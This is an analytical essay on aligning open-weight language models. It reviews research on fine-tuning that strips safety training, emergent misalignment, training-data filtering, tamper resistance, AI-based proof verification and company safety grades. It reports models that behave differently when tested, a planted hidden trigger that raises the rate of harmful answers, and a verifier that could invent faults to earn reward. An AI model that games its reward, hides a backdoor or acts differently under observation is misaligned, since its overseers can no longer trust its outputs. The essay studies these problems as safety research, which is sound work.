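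Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. An attacker's email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to open a harmful attachment. The text is ordinary and the model never sees the attachment, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

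This argument applies even if nobody can retrain the model to remove its refusals, because the attacker doesn't need to remove them. It also applies to closed models. For harms that depend on context, it is probably a stronger objection to learned refusals than the incoherence argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim mostly to misuse, and even there they make exceptions for material such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection, and they say that aligning models isn't useless. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Given the exceptions, the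 two sides don't seem very far apart.

Their example from biology is less convincing than the one about email. They argue that the only sure way to keep a model from helping a bioterrorist is to have it refuse all help with bioengineering, since most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary. But besides training the model to refuse, a developer can try to keep a narrow body of dangerous knowledge out of it.

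In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor extended the claim to misalignment, arguing in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the main defence against it "lies downstream". They expect organisations to give an AI system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way to the shop, its owners would switch it off and have it redesigned. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem to be dealt with during development and after deployment.

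People can see the robot's fault, but a trial period is much less useful against an agent whose investment advice only looks good, because the owner can't tell that the trial is going badly. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Meta found with Muse Spark 1.1. Redesigning the robot is also a job for whoever trained it. The same essay counts the ability to examine a system's internals among the defender's advantages, and calls for research on designs that are less likely to exploit a badly specified goal. Both are alignment research, so even the most developed version of the downstream view depends on someone doing that research.

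### How easily safety training comes off

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues took two models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests and trained them further on ordinary, harmless data. The models were Llama-2-7b-Chat, which is open-weight, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. The team then gave each model 330 forbidden requests and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst possible score.

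| Model | Harmless dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

In the first row, the number of worst answers from Llama rose from 1 to 53 after a single pass of training on a popular set of instructions and helpful replies. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may work against its habit of refusing. Deliberate damage was far worse, as training the same Llama model on a small set of harmful examples raised the share of worst answers to about 80%.

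These models are old, but the experiment is still useful because it distinguishes accidental damage from deliberate attacks. The accidental damage was serious but partial, since about five in six of Llama's answers still avoided the worst score. It was also partly preventable, because mixing safety examples into GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmless training data cut the rate of worst-score answers from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%. A firm like the one that made Heron-Vet should therefore include such examples and then test again, because it can't assume that Alder's safety training is still intact.

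GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights never left OpenAI's servers, so the vulnerability isn't peculiar to open release, although OpenAI, unlike Alder, can watch for it.

### Why the problem grows with the model

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured what a model can do for an attacker before and after someone removes its safeguards (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). They tested five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

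They multiplied a model's compliance, the share of dangerous requests it answers instead of refusing, by its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions that test knowledge related to weapons. They did this because a model is of little use to an attacker if it knows a lot but refuses to answer, or if it answers everything but knows nothing.

For biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But removing them raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%. At 95% compliance, an altered model's combined score would be about 0.52 with the smallest model's accuracy and 0.81 with the largest's. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. The difference between the original and altered models' scores, which the team calls the safety gap, therefore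 widens as models grow.

This happens because the safety training changed the models' responses without removing their knowledge. A developer who tests only the finished model will see a low and fairly steady score across generations, even as the score an attacker can get by retraining the model keeps rising.

The combined score is a rough measure, because someone guessing at random would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, and a model that can answer them may still be poor at helping with an actual weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist retraining. The 70-billion-parameter Llama complied much more often than the other Llama models even before it was altered. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning made the models' answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse,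 but the loss was smaller for large models and a second method caused almost none, so nobody can count on it for protection.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can do more than weaken refusals. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment in 2025. If the veterinary firm's records came from a careless clinic and taught Heron-Vet to recommend bad doses, the model might also start giving malicious advice about money or marriage, which the records never mentioned.

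The misbehaviour is broad but varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the cause of this variation. They tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task, and found none that taught the task equally well while leaving the model better aligned elsewhere. They also found that they could use the model's internal activity, recorded as it read the test questions before the fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

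The second result is encouraging because, if the weak points are partly visible before anyone fine-tunes the model, an upstream developer could look for them before release and warn people about them. Nobody has shown that this works for a large commercial model. But it would be strange to ask the veterinary firm to do it instead, since the firm would have to understand Heron's internals better than Alder does.

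### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If safety training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, one remedy is to keep that knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data with biology text that could help someone make a weapon removed.

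The filter first searched every document for terms from a list, and passed more than 90% of the documents without further checks. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search had flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense, but much worse on questions about dangerous biology.

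The team then trained the filtered models on text about the forbidden subjects. The filtering remained effective through up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this training. Protections added after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps, often within a few dozen.

Harmless fine-tuning didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge either. The team also tested circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. It worked about as well as filtering when nobody tampered with the model, but it quickly stopped working under harmless fine-tuning. Filtering would therefore suit a firm like the veterinary one, which means no harm and may not know which protections its fine-tuning weakens.

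The protection fails if someone puts the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary, because filtering had removed certain facts but left the ability to read and reason about a text. Circuit breaking helped by interfering with the model's use of the summary, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

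How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. Someone who can give the model the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. But an agent with a search tool can look for the papers itself. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that a model that lacks knowledge of a field might also search it badly. They knew of no direct test of this on large models.

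A limit of 10,000 steps is also low, since that much extra training used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and they expect the shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle. The research dataset they used, along with its companions and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and it was a fairly harmless substitute for the text an attacker would need. A government could easily pay that much, though it would be a serious expense for a lone attacker.

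The models were small, had not been trained as chatbots or agents, and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many parameters. Filtering also doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective in gpt-oss, and that comparisons are difficult because developers seldom say how much they filtered. Still, the results from these small models are the best evidence so far that a decision made before release can survive a good deal of retraining.

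### Knowledge and disposition

Alignment is mostly about what a system tends to do, and filtering seems to be much worse at changing that. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on data after removing toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini's models and found that filtering didn't consistently make them harder to retrain.

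They hypothesise that this is because a model's knowledge and disposition come from different places. A technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that has never seen those documents can't easily reconstruct it. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a bad request, doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can pick it up from almost anything, and a little fine-tuning can bring it out. A model may even need to have seen some harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it, much as New America argued about filtering violent language out of the college chatbot.

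O'Brien and colleagues also had another AI model write misleading versions of the dangerous biology texts and included these in the later part of training, hoping to replace the filtered knowledge with false beliefs. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on such texts often increased the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The team suspects that the texts made the models familiar with the subject without giving them a coherent set of wrong beliefs.

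Casper and colleagues think choosing the training data could in principle shape a model's tendencies as well as its knowledge. But the lasting successes they cite involve whole technical subjects. They conclude that filtering the data doesn't build durable protection for simple tendencies such as toxicity or refusal. So there is no good evidence here that a developer can use pretraining data to give a model an honest or careful disposition that survives determined fine-tuning.

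The longest-lasting protection covers knowledge of biology, whereas scalable alignment research aims to produce a disposition to do honest work when nobody can check it. This weakens the hope of building alignment permanently into open weights.

### The state of the research in March 2026

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, several of them about tamper resistance. They state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make this harder.

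Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best last only several hundred training steps, and the more resistant ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Outsiders have good reason to try harder than inventors to break a method. The results in *Deep Ignorance* come from the team that built the protection, and Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers, so an independent attack on the filtered models would be useful.

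Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of training steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they don't know whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to create a real barrier. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure resistance. Some count steps, while others count tokens or computing power, which makes their results hard to compare. A protection that survives one form of tampering can also fail against another.

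Casper and colleagues also read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organisation, to see which safeguards the developers described.

| Safeguard | Models whose reports mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
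| Release in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace the model and its derivatives | 0 of 10 |

Developers may do more than they report, and Meta has since promised to retrain models in dangerous fields before releasing their weights. But the table suggests that difficulty isn't the only reason so few models have tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues think private developers have little incentive to work on it, because the work is expensive and the result is always imperfect. They still consider it worthwhile, since several imperfect measures together can reduce harm substantially.

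### Where the incoherence argument is strong

The argument is close to right about deliberate misuse. The attacker has time, can try any method, and needs to succeed only once. He may not have to alter a model himself, because people have already published thousands of open-weight language models altered to remove their safeguards. A refusal in Heron's weights will discourage the casual poisoner who would have given up anyway, but it won't stop someone who looks for one of these altered models on Hugging Face.

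Narayanan and Kapoor make the most sensible recommendation here, which is to screen orders for synthetic biology products and track access to dangerous materials (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Knight First Amendment Institute). These checks work whichever model an attacker used, and even if he used none. Filtering the training data can add to them by making the attacker's preparation slower and more expensive.

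The value of safeguards that some users remove depends on whether a few unprotected copies can cause most of the harm. Suppose 100,000 people run Heron and 100 of them strip its safeguards. Safeguards against bad medical advice keep nearly all their benefit, because such advice hurts one person at a time and 99.9% of copies are still protected. But the 100 unprotected copies may be enough for someone to engineer an epidemic, and the safeguards on the other 99,900 would do almost nothing to prevent it.

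If a misaligned system could cause loss of control only when very widely used, aligning the version that most people run would remove most of the risk. But if a single altered copy of some future model could cause a catastrophe, aligning the original wouldn't prevent it, and the sensible choice would be to keep the weights private. The developer would still have to align that model, since a misaligned model is dangerous on a company's own servers too.

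### Where it is weak

Many users never retrain a model. They download one, or use an app built on one, and get the behaviour that the upstream developer trained into it. The privacy gap that Meta measured between Qwen and Gemma affects all of these users, whether or not someone else retrains a different copy.

When people fine-tune a model for an honest purpose, its protections need to survive only ordinary training, which is a much lower standard than surviving an attack. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* met this standard for dangerous biology, and Qi and colleagues partly met it using safety examples. Research on this problem has a clear target and some early success, so it is odd to call it senseless.

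Faults already in a model at release are a harder case for the argument. Suppose Alder's reviewers taught Heron to sound confident even when its calculations did not support what it said. Every copy starts with that fault. The freedom to retrain the model doesn't help the veterinary firm, because the firm doesn't know there is anything to correct. Ordinary testing may not reveal the fault. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst kind of answer to only 4.2% of forbidden requests in a normal safety test, but to 63.3% when the requests contained a hidden trigger. They planted that fault on purpose, but the result shows that a downstream developer can't rely on a good test score to rule out faults in a model it didn't train.

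Retraining can also undo the alignment of a model's weights without destroying the method used to align them. If somebody finds a reliable way to check 40,000 lines of code that no person can follow, Alder can still use it on the next model after Heron is retrained, the veterinary firm can use it on Heron-Vet, and a rival can use it on a different model. Published methods are probably worth more when weights are open than when they are closed, because many more people are training models and few of them can afford to invent their own methods.

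None of this gives Alder a guarantee that alignment will last, and the incoherence argument relies heavily on treating that as decisive. A landlord can't guarantee that tenants will leave the batteries in their smoke alarms, but it still makes sense to fit alarms and to design ones that are harder to disable by accident. Closed models also lack a guarantee, since users find ways round their refusals and thieves could steal the weights. Requiring one would therefore rule out aligning any model, open or closed.

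The argument also assumes that people who retrain a model get the model they want. This is roughly true for refusals, because removing one is easy and the result is easy to see. It is much less clear for goals. Someone who retrains a highly capable Heron to manage a company's finances in his own favour can't easily tell whether it is doing so, because he can't follow its work any better than Alder could. Emergent misalignment suggests that he may also change a good deal unintentionally. To be sure of what he has made, he would need the methods that scalable alignment research is trying to find.

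## Is scalable alignment research only deferred, and to whom?

Under the third verdict, somebody has to find these methods, but open-weight developers needn't do it now. They could do it later, copy the closed laboratories, rely on outside researchers, or wait for AI systems that can do the research. This is the most plausible of the three verdicts, because a company several months behind the frontier might sensibly let richer rivals work on the hardest problems first. Whether that is safe depends on who is doing the research now and how soon open-weight developers get the results.

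### Models that judge AI outputs

Open-weight developers have published a fair amount on how AI systems can check AI outputs, although mostly to make their models more capable.

Researchers at Meta have worked on an approach they call self-rewarding, in which a model writes answers, grades them, and learns from its own grades, so training needs fewer human ratings. Weston and Foerster (2025) report in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that using a language model as a judge is now standard at the frontier. They also list two unsolved problems with self-grading, which are how to confirm that the model's judgements are reliable and how to confirm that they fit human values. Scalable oversight has the same two problems.

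Weston and Foerster, of Meta's research lab FAIR, propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI that is good at doing research with people, rather than AI that improves itself without them. Developers would write tests for skills such as choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors, then train models on those skills, much as they already do for coding. Weston and Foerster expect this to bring faster progress, more chances for people to steer it, and safer results, so they are aiming at both capability and alignment.

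Weston and Foerster's position paper reports no experiments, and it has an obvious difficulty. They expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and a human partner who can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one has little control. But they want this research under way now, "not added on later when systems are fully deployed and it is too late," so two of Meta's own researchers reject the third verdict.

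DeepSeek has published more experiments. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) for questions with no answer key. It writes principles suited to the question, criticises each answer against them, and scores it from 1 to 10. It repeats this several times with different principles and adds up the scores, and a second model helps filter out poor judgements.

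The method was meant to provide a better training signal for general tasks, but it still depends on someone knowing which answers are good. In an early test on hard chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles, 75.9 with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8 when the team kept only the principles that had led to the right verdict.

### How DeepSeek taught a model to check proofs

DeepSeek's work on mathematical proofs comes closer to supervising what people can't easily check. A model can reach a correct final answer by bad reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues therefore trained a model to judge the reasoning itself (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025).

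1. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had a model write the proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed).
2. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and then predict the experts' score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.
3. The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing the faults. So experts graded its critiques too, and the team trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades to check whether the reported faults were real. With this check added to the reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as the meta-verifier judged it.
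4. They trained a generator to write a proof and then assess it. Before this, a model that wrote and checked a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The proof now earned up to 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment up to 0.24.
5. As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find. The team had the verifier examine each new proof many times, and had the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. A proof got a low score if enough of the harshest critiques held up, and full marks if no critique did. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

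In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

The fourth step rewards the generator for reporting a mistake. The figures below use DeepSeek's formula and assume that the verifier scores the proof correctly and that an accurate self-assessment gets full marks.

| Proof | The generator's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
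| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. With a lot of computing power, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts checked these proofs.

Shao and colleagues present this work as a way to more capable mathematical AI and don't describe it as alignment research, but it is still relevant to alignment. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) describes two routes to scalable oversight. Strong models can supply the feedback themselves, or critic models can help people supply it. DeepSeek started with the verifier pointing out possible faults to human graders, and ended with models supplying the feedback themselves.

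Repeated checking works well on flaws that the verifier sometimes catches. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of spotting a flaw, 64 attempts (the number DeepSeek used in its most thorough searches) will spot it at least once 99.9% of the time. But if the verifier never recognises some kind of flaw, 64 attempts are no better than one. The proof then gets full marks, and that label trains the next verifier to accept such proofs. DeepSeek reports that its automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but it could find this out only because experts were still able to check the proofs.

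The method would also be harder to use outside mathematics. A proof contains everything needed to judge whether it is valid, but judging whether Heron's 40,000 lines of code do what a clinic wanted also requires knowing the clinic's intentions.

### How independent graders rate the companies' plans

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives the most recent grades for companies' plans to control highly capable AI. Its "existential safety" category has four parts: the company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people, its monitoring of models used inside the company, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Seven outside experts did the grading, though not every expert graded every category, and each decided how much weight to give each part. An F means a company has no credible strategy or adds to the danger,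 and a D means it has a weak strategy.

The table shows these grades alongside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). It also gives the institute's count of papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment.

| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | D+ | 46 |
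| Google DeepMind | D | D | 40 |
| OpenAI | D | D+ | 28 |
| Meta | F | F | 9 |
| Alibaba | F | F | 4 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0 |
| Z.AI | F | F | 0 |
| xAI | F | F | 0 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0 |

The companies that keep their best models closed wrote 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%. OpenAI and Google also release some weights, so the companies don't divide neatly into open and closed. The institute's head wants governments to pause advanced AI development, and its staff chose what to measure, so it isn't a neutral party. But the gap is so large that different measures probably wouldn't close it.

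The count leaves out research aimed at capability, which is presumably why DeepSeek has a zero despite its work on reward models and proofs. A company with a zero may still have published work useful for supervision. But the zero suggests that such work appears when it also improves the product, and a developer can't rely on that for every problem.

Companies could also answer a survey, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta replied that it had published a plan for keeping highly capable AI controllable, citing its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The institute's staff didn't accept this as a strategy, though they acknowledged that Meta had begun to engage with the subject. The framework sets out tests for loss of control but no method for supervising work that people can't follow.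 Meta has also promised to publish a description of how it intends each frontier model to behave, including whether the model accepts being shut down, which would at least let outsiders test the model against that description.

Z.AI replied that it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was moving quickly and many solutions were uncertain. It also said that it keeps records of all internal use of its models for at least 30 days and watches for suspicious outputs as they appear. Outsiders can't confirm this, but the reply is a good reason not to treat the lack of a published research agenda as proof that a company does no research. The companies that didn't reply could also have unpublished research, but unpublished methods are of little use to people who build on the weights.

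Z.AI's disclosures about its staff suggest that it focuses mostly on current products. Its Safety Center has more than ten technical employees, who work on tasks such as preventing jailbreaks and building safety classifiers. The index covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it doesn't include the framework that Z.AI helped write in November. That framework would probably help Z.AI's grade for safety frameworks more than its grade here, because it leaves loss of control to a companion document.

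The reviewers also thought that the Chinese companies leave much of this to the state. They described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity". China's guidance gives a broad direction, that AI must always stay under human control, but no method for achieving it.

### Copying from the closed laboratories

Open-weight developers already borrow methods from closed laboratories. Liu and colleagues credit the idea of judging answers by written principles to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, and they trained their reward model on top of Google's open-weight Gemma 2. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) described models that help people find errors in AI-written code. It also reported that even ordinary ChatGPT had significant potential to help human reviewers, which a developer with a modest budget could have tried.

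Copying works only if the leading laboratories publish. Weston and Foerster write that several companies are moving away from open research. The index's counts don't show such a shift in safety research so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published 38 of the counted papers in 2025 and 20 in the first five months of 2026, an annual rate of 48. The two periods may not be fully comparable, because the institute's staff added the newer papers to a list that someone else had compiled up to July 2025. The laboratories could also publish a steady number of papers while keeping their most valuable methods private.

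Some methods are hard to pass on even when they are widely known. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with one of its strongest reasoning models, which reviews everything an agent writes and does, including its reasoning, and alerts the company to suspicious actions. Alder could do the same for its own internal agents, but it couldn't put the monitor into Heron's weights, so the veterinary start-up would have to run and pay for a second powerful model itself. If Alder instead trained Heron to be more honest, the start-up would at least get that improvement with the download.

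A developer that plans to adopt the leading companies' solution is relying on one that they don't yet have. The index's reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and graded them above the rest mainly for their research and their support of outsiders.

### Outside researchers

Open-weight developers make their largest contribution to alignment research by releasing the weights. A researcher who wants to know why a model gives a dishonest answer can look inside an open-weight model, change part of it, and see whether the answer changes. A chat window doesn't allow this. The 2026 work on emergent misalignment described earlier depended on access to the model's internals, because it used internal activity to predict where the model would later misbehave. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let other teams repeat an experiment on the same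 model, and let researchers with little money build on existing systems instead of training their own.

Governments also benefit from open weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists some work by the institute's Model Transparency team as safety research that requires weights.

The index gives open-weight developers some credit for this and describes their releases as "de facto deep access". DeepSeek has also released copies of its models from partway through training, which researchers can use to study how a behaviour develops. Anthropic, by comparison, reserves deeper access for a very small number of testing partners. On this measure, the companies graded F do more for an ordinary university laboratory than some graded D+.

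The index found no programmes at Meta, DeepSeek, Z.AI, Alibaba or Mistral to fund or mentor outside safety researchers. By contrast, OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to an alignment research fund created by AISI, and the index lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives $5 million to $15 million a year. So when an open-weight developer leaves alignment research to outsiders, its closed rivals may well be funding that work.

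Outsiders also work with models that are some months behind the best ones. For much research this doesn't matter, since a team can study the supervision problem on a smaller scale by asking a non-expert, or a weaker model, to oversee an open-weight model. But some failures may appear only in the most capable systems, and the companies that train those systems will see the failures first. Researchers who have the weights but not the training data have to guess where a behaviour came from.

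### Leaving the work to AI systems

AI systems might eventually do most of the research. Weston and Foerster hope that systems with superhuman ability in machine learning theory could help people build provably safe AI. In its safety policy, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic expects AI to do much of the research and analysis behind future risk assessments, and recognises that capable systems could deceive the people who rely on that analysis.

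Alignment research is hard to defer entirely because people may be unable to check an alignment method that an AI system has devised, just as they may be unable to check the inventions of a self-improving system. Somebody needs a trustworthy way to check research done by AI systems before handing alignment research over to them.

DeepSeek found that confirming a reported fault in a proof is easier than finding one from scratch, which is mildly encouraging. If the same is true of alignment research, moderate work on oversight now could let people safely delegate much more later. It may not be, because a proof is already sound or unsound when someone checks it, while an alignment method has to work on systems that don't exist yet.

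### What a delay would cost

Open-weight developers have some time, because their models reach each level of ability later than the best closed models. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months in cyber abilities, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older.

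These figures cover only cyber skills, and AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what the open-weight models can do. It also warns that the results don't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. The lag may therefore differ for whatever abilities first make a model's work too hard to supervise.

Suppose closed models first need a new oversight method in January 2027, and open-weight models trail them by 6 months. Open-weight models will then need the method from July 2027. If researchers find it within 6 months and Alder adopts it immediately, waiting makes no difference, because the first Heron that needs the method will have it at release. If researchers take 12 months to find it, until January 2028, and a new Heron comes out every three months, the July and October 2027 models will lack it.

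The gap is the time until the method arrives, plus the time developers take to adopt it, minus the lag. The table assumes that adoption takes no time.

| Lag of open-weight models | Method takes 6 months | Method takes 12 months | Method takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months without it | 8 months | 14 months |
| 6 months | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10 months | None | 2 months | 8 months |

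A shorter lag leaves less time for copying. Using the midpoints of AISI's two ranges, the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5, so a method that takes 12 months to be adopted would now leave a gap of 6.5 months instead of 4. Each additional month of delay in adoption adds a month to the gap. There are signs that open-weight developers are behind in safety as well as ability. In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (December 2026) reports that leading models differ widely in how they behave as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models do worst. Weaker abilities might explain part of this difference, but one would expect it to be smaller if developers quickly copied whatever works.

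A closed laboratory can have a gap too, if it keeps developing models before anyone has found the method. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own. But once someone finds the method, a closed laboratory can apply it to its hosted model and retire the old one. The July and October versions of Heron, and anything people have built on them, will remain available permanently.

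How much those two versions matter depends on the danger. Most users will probably move to newer and better models within a year or so, which limits the harm from ordinary mistakes. Better-aligned systems may also help people deal with the older ones. Neither would help much if a single copy, misused or out of anyone's control, could cause a catastrophe.

Alder could avoid the gap without doing any of the research itself by keeping the July model closed until the method exists. This would delay the open release by some months, but Alder could still sell access to the model on its own servers in the meantime. Leaving the research to others is therefore defensible if a developer is prepared to delay the release until they finish, but publishing on schedule regardless is risky.
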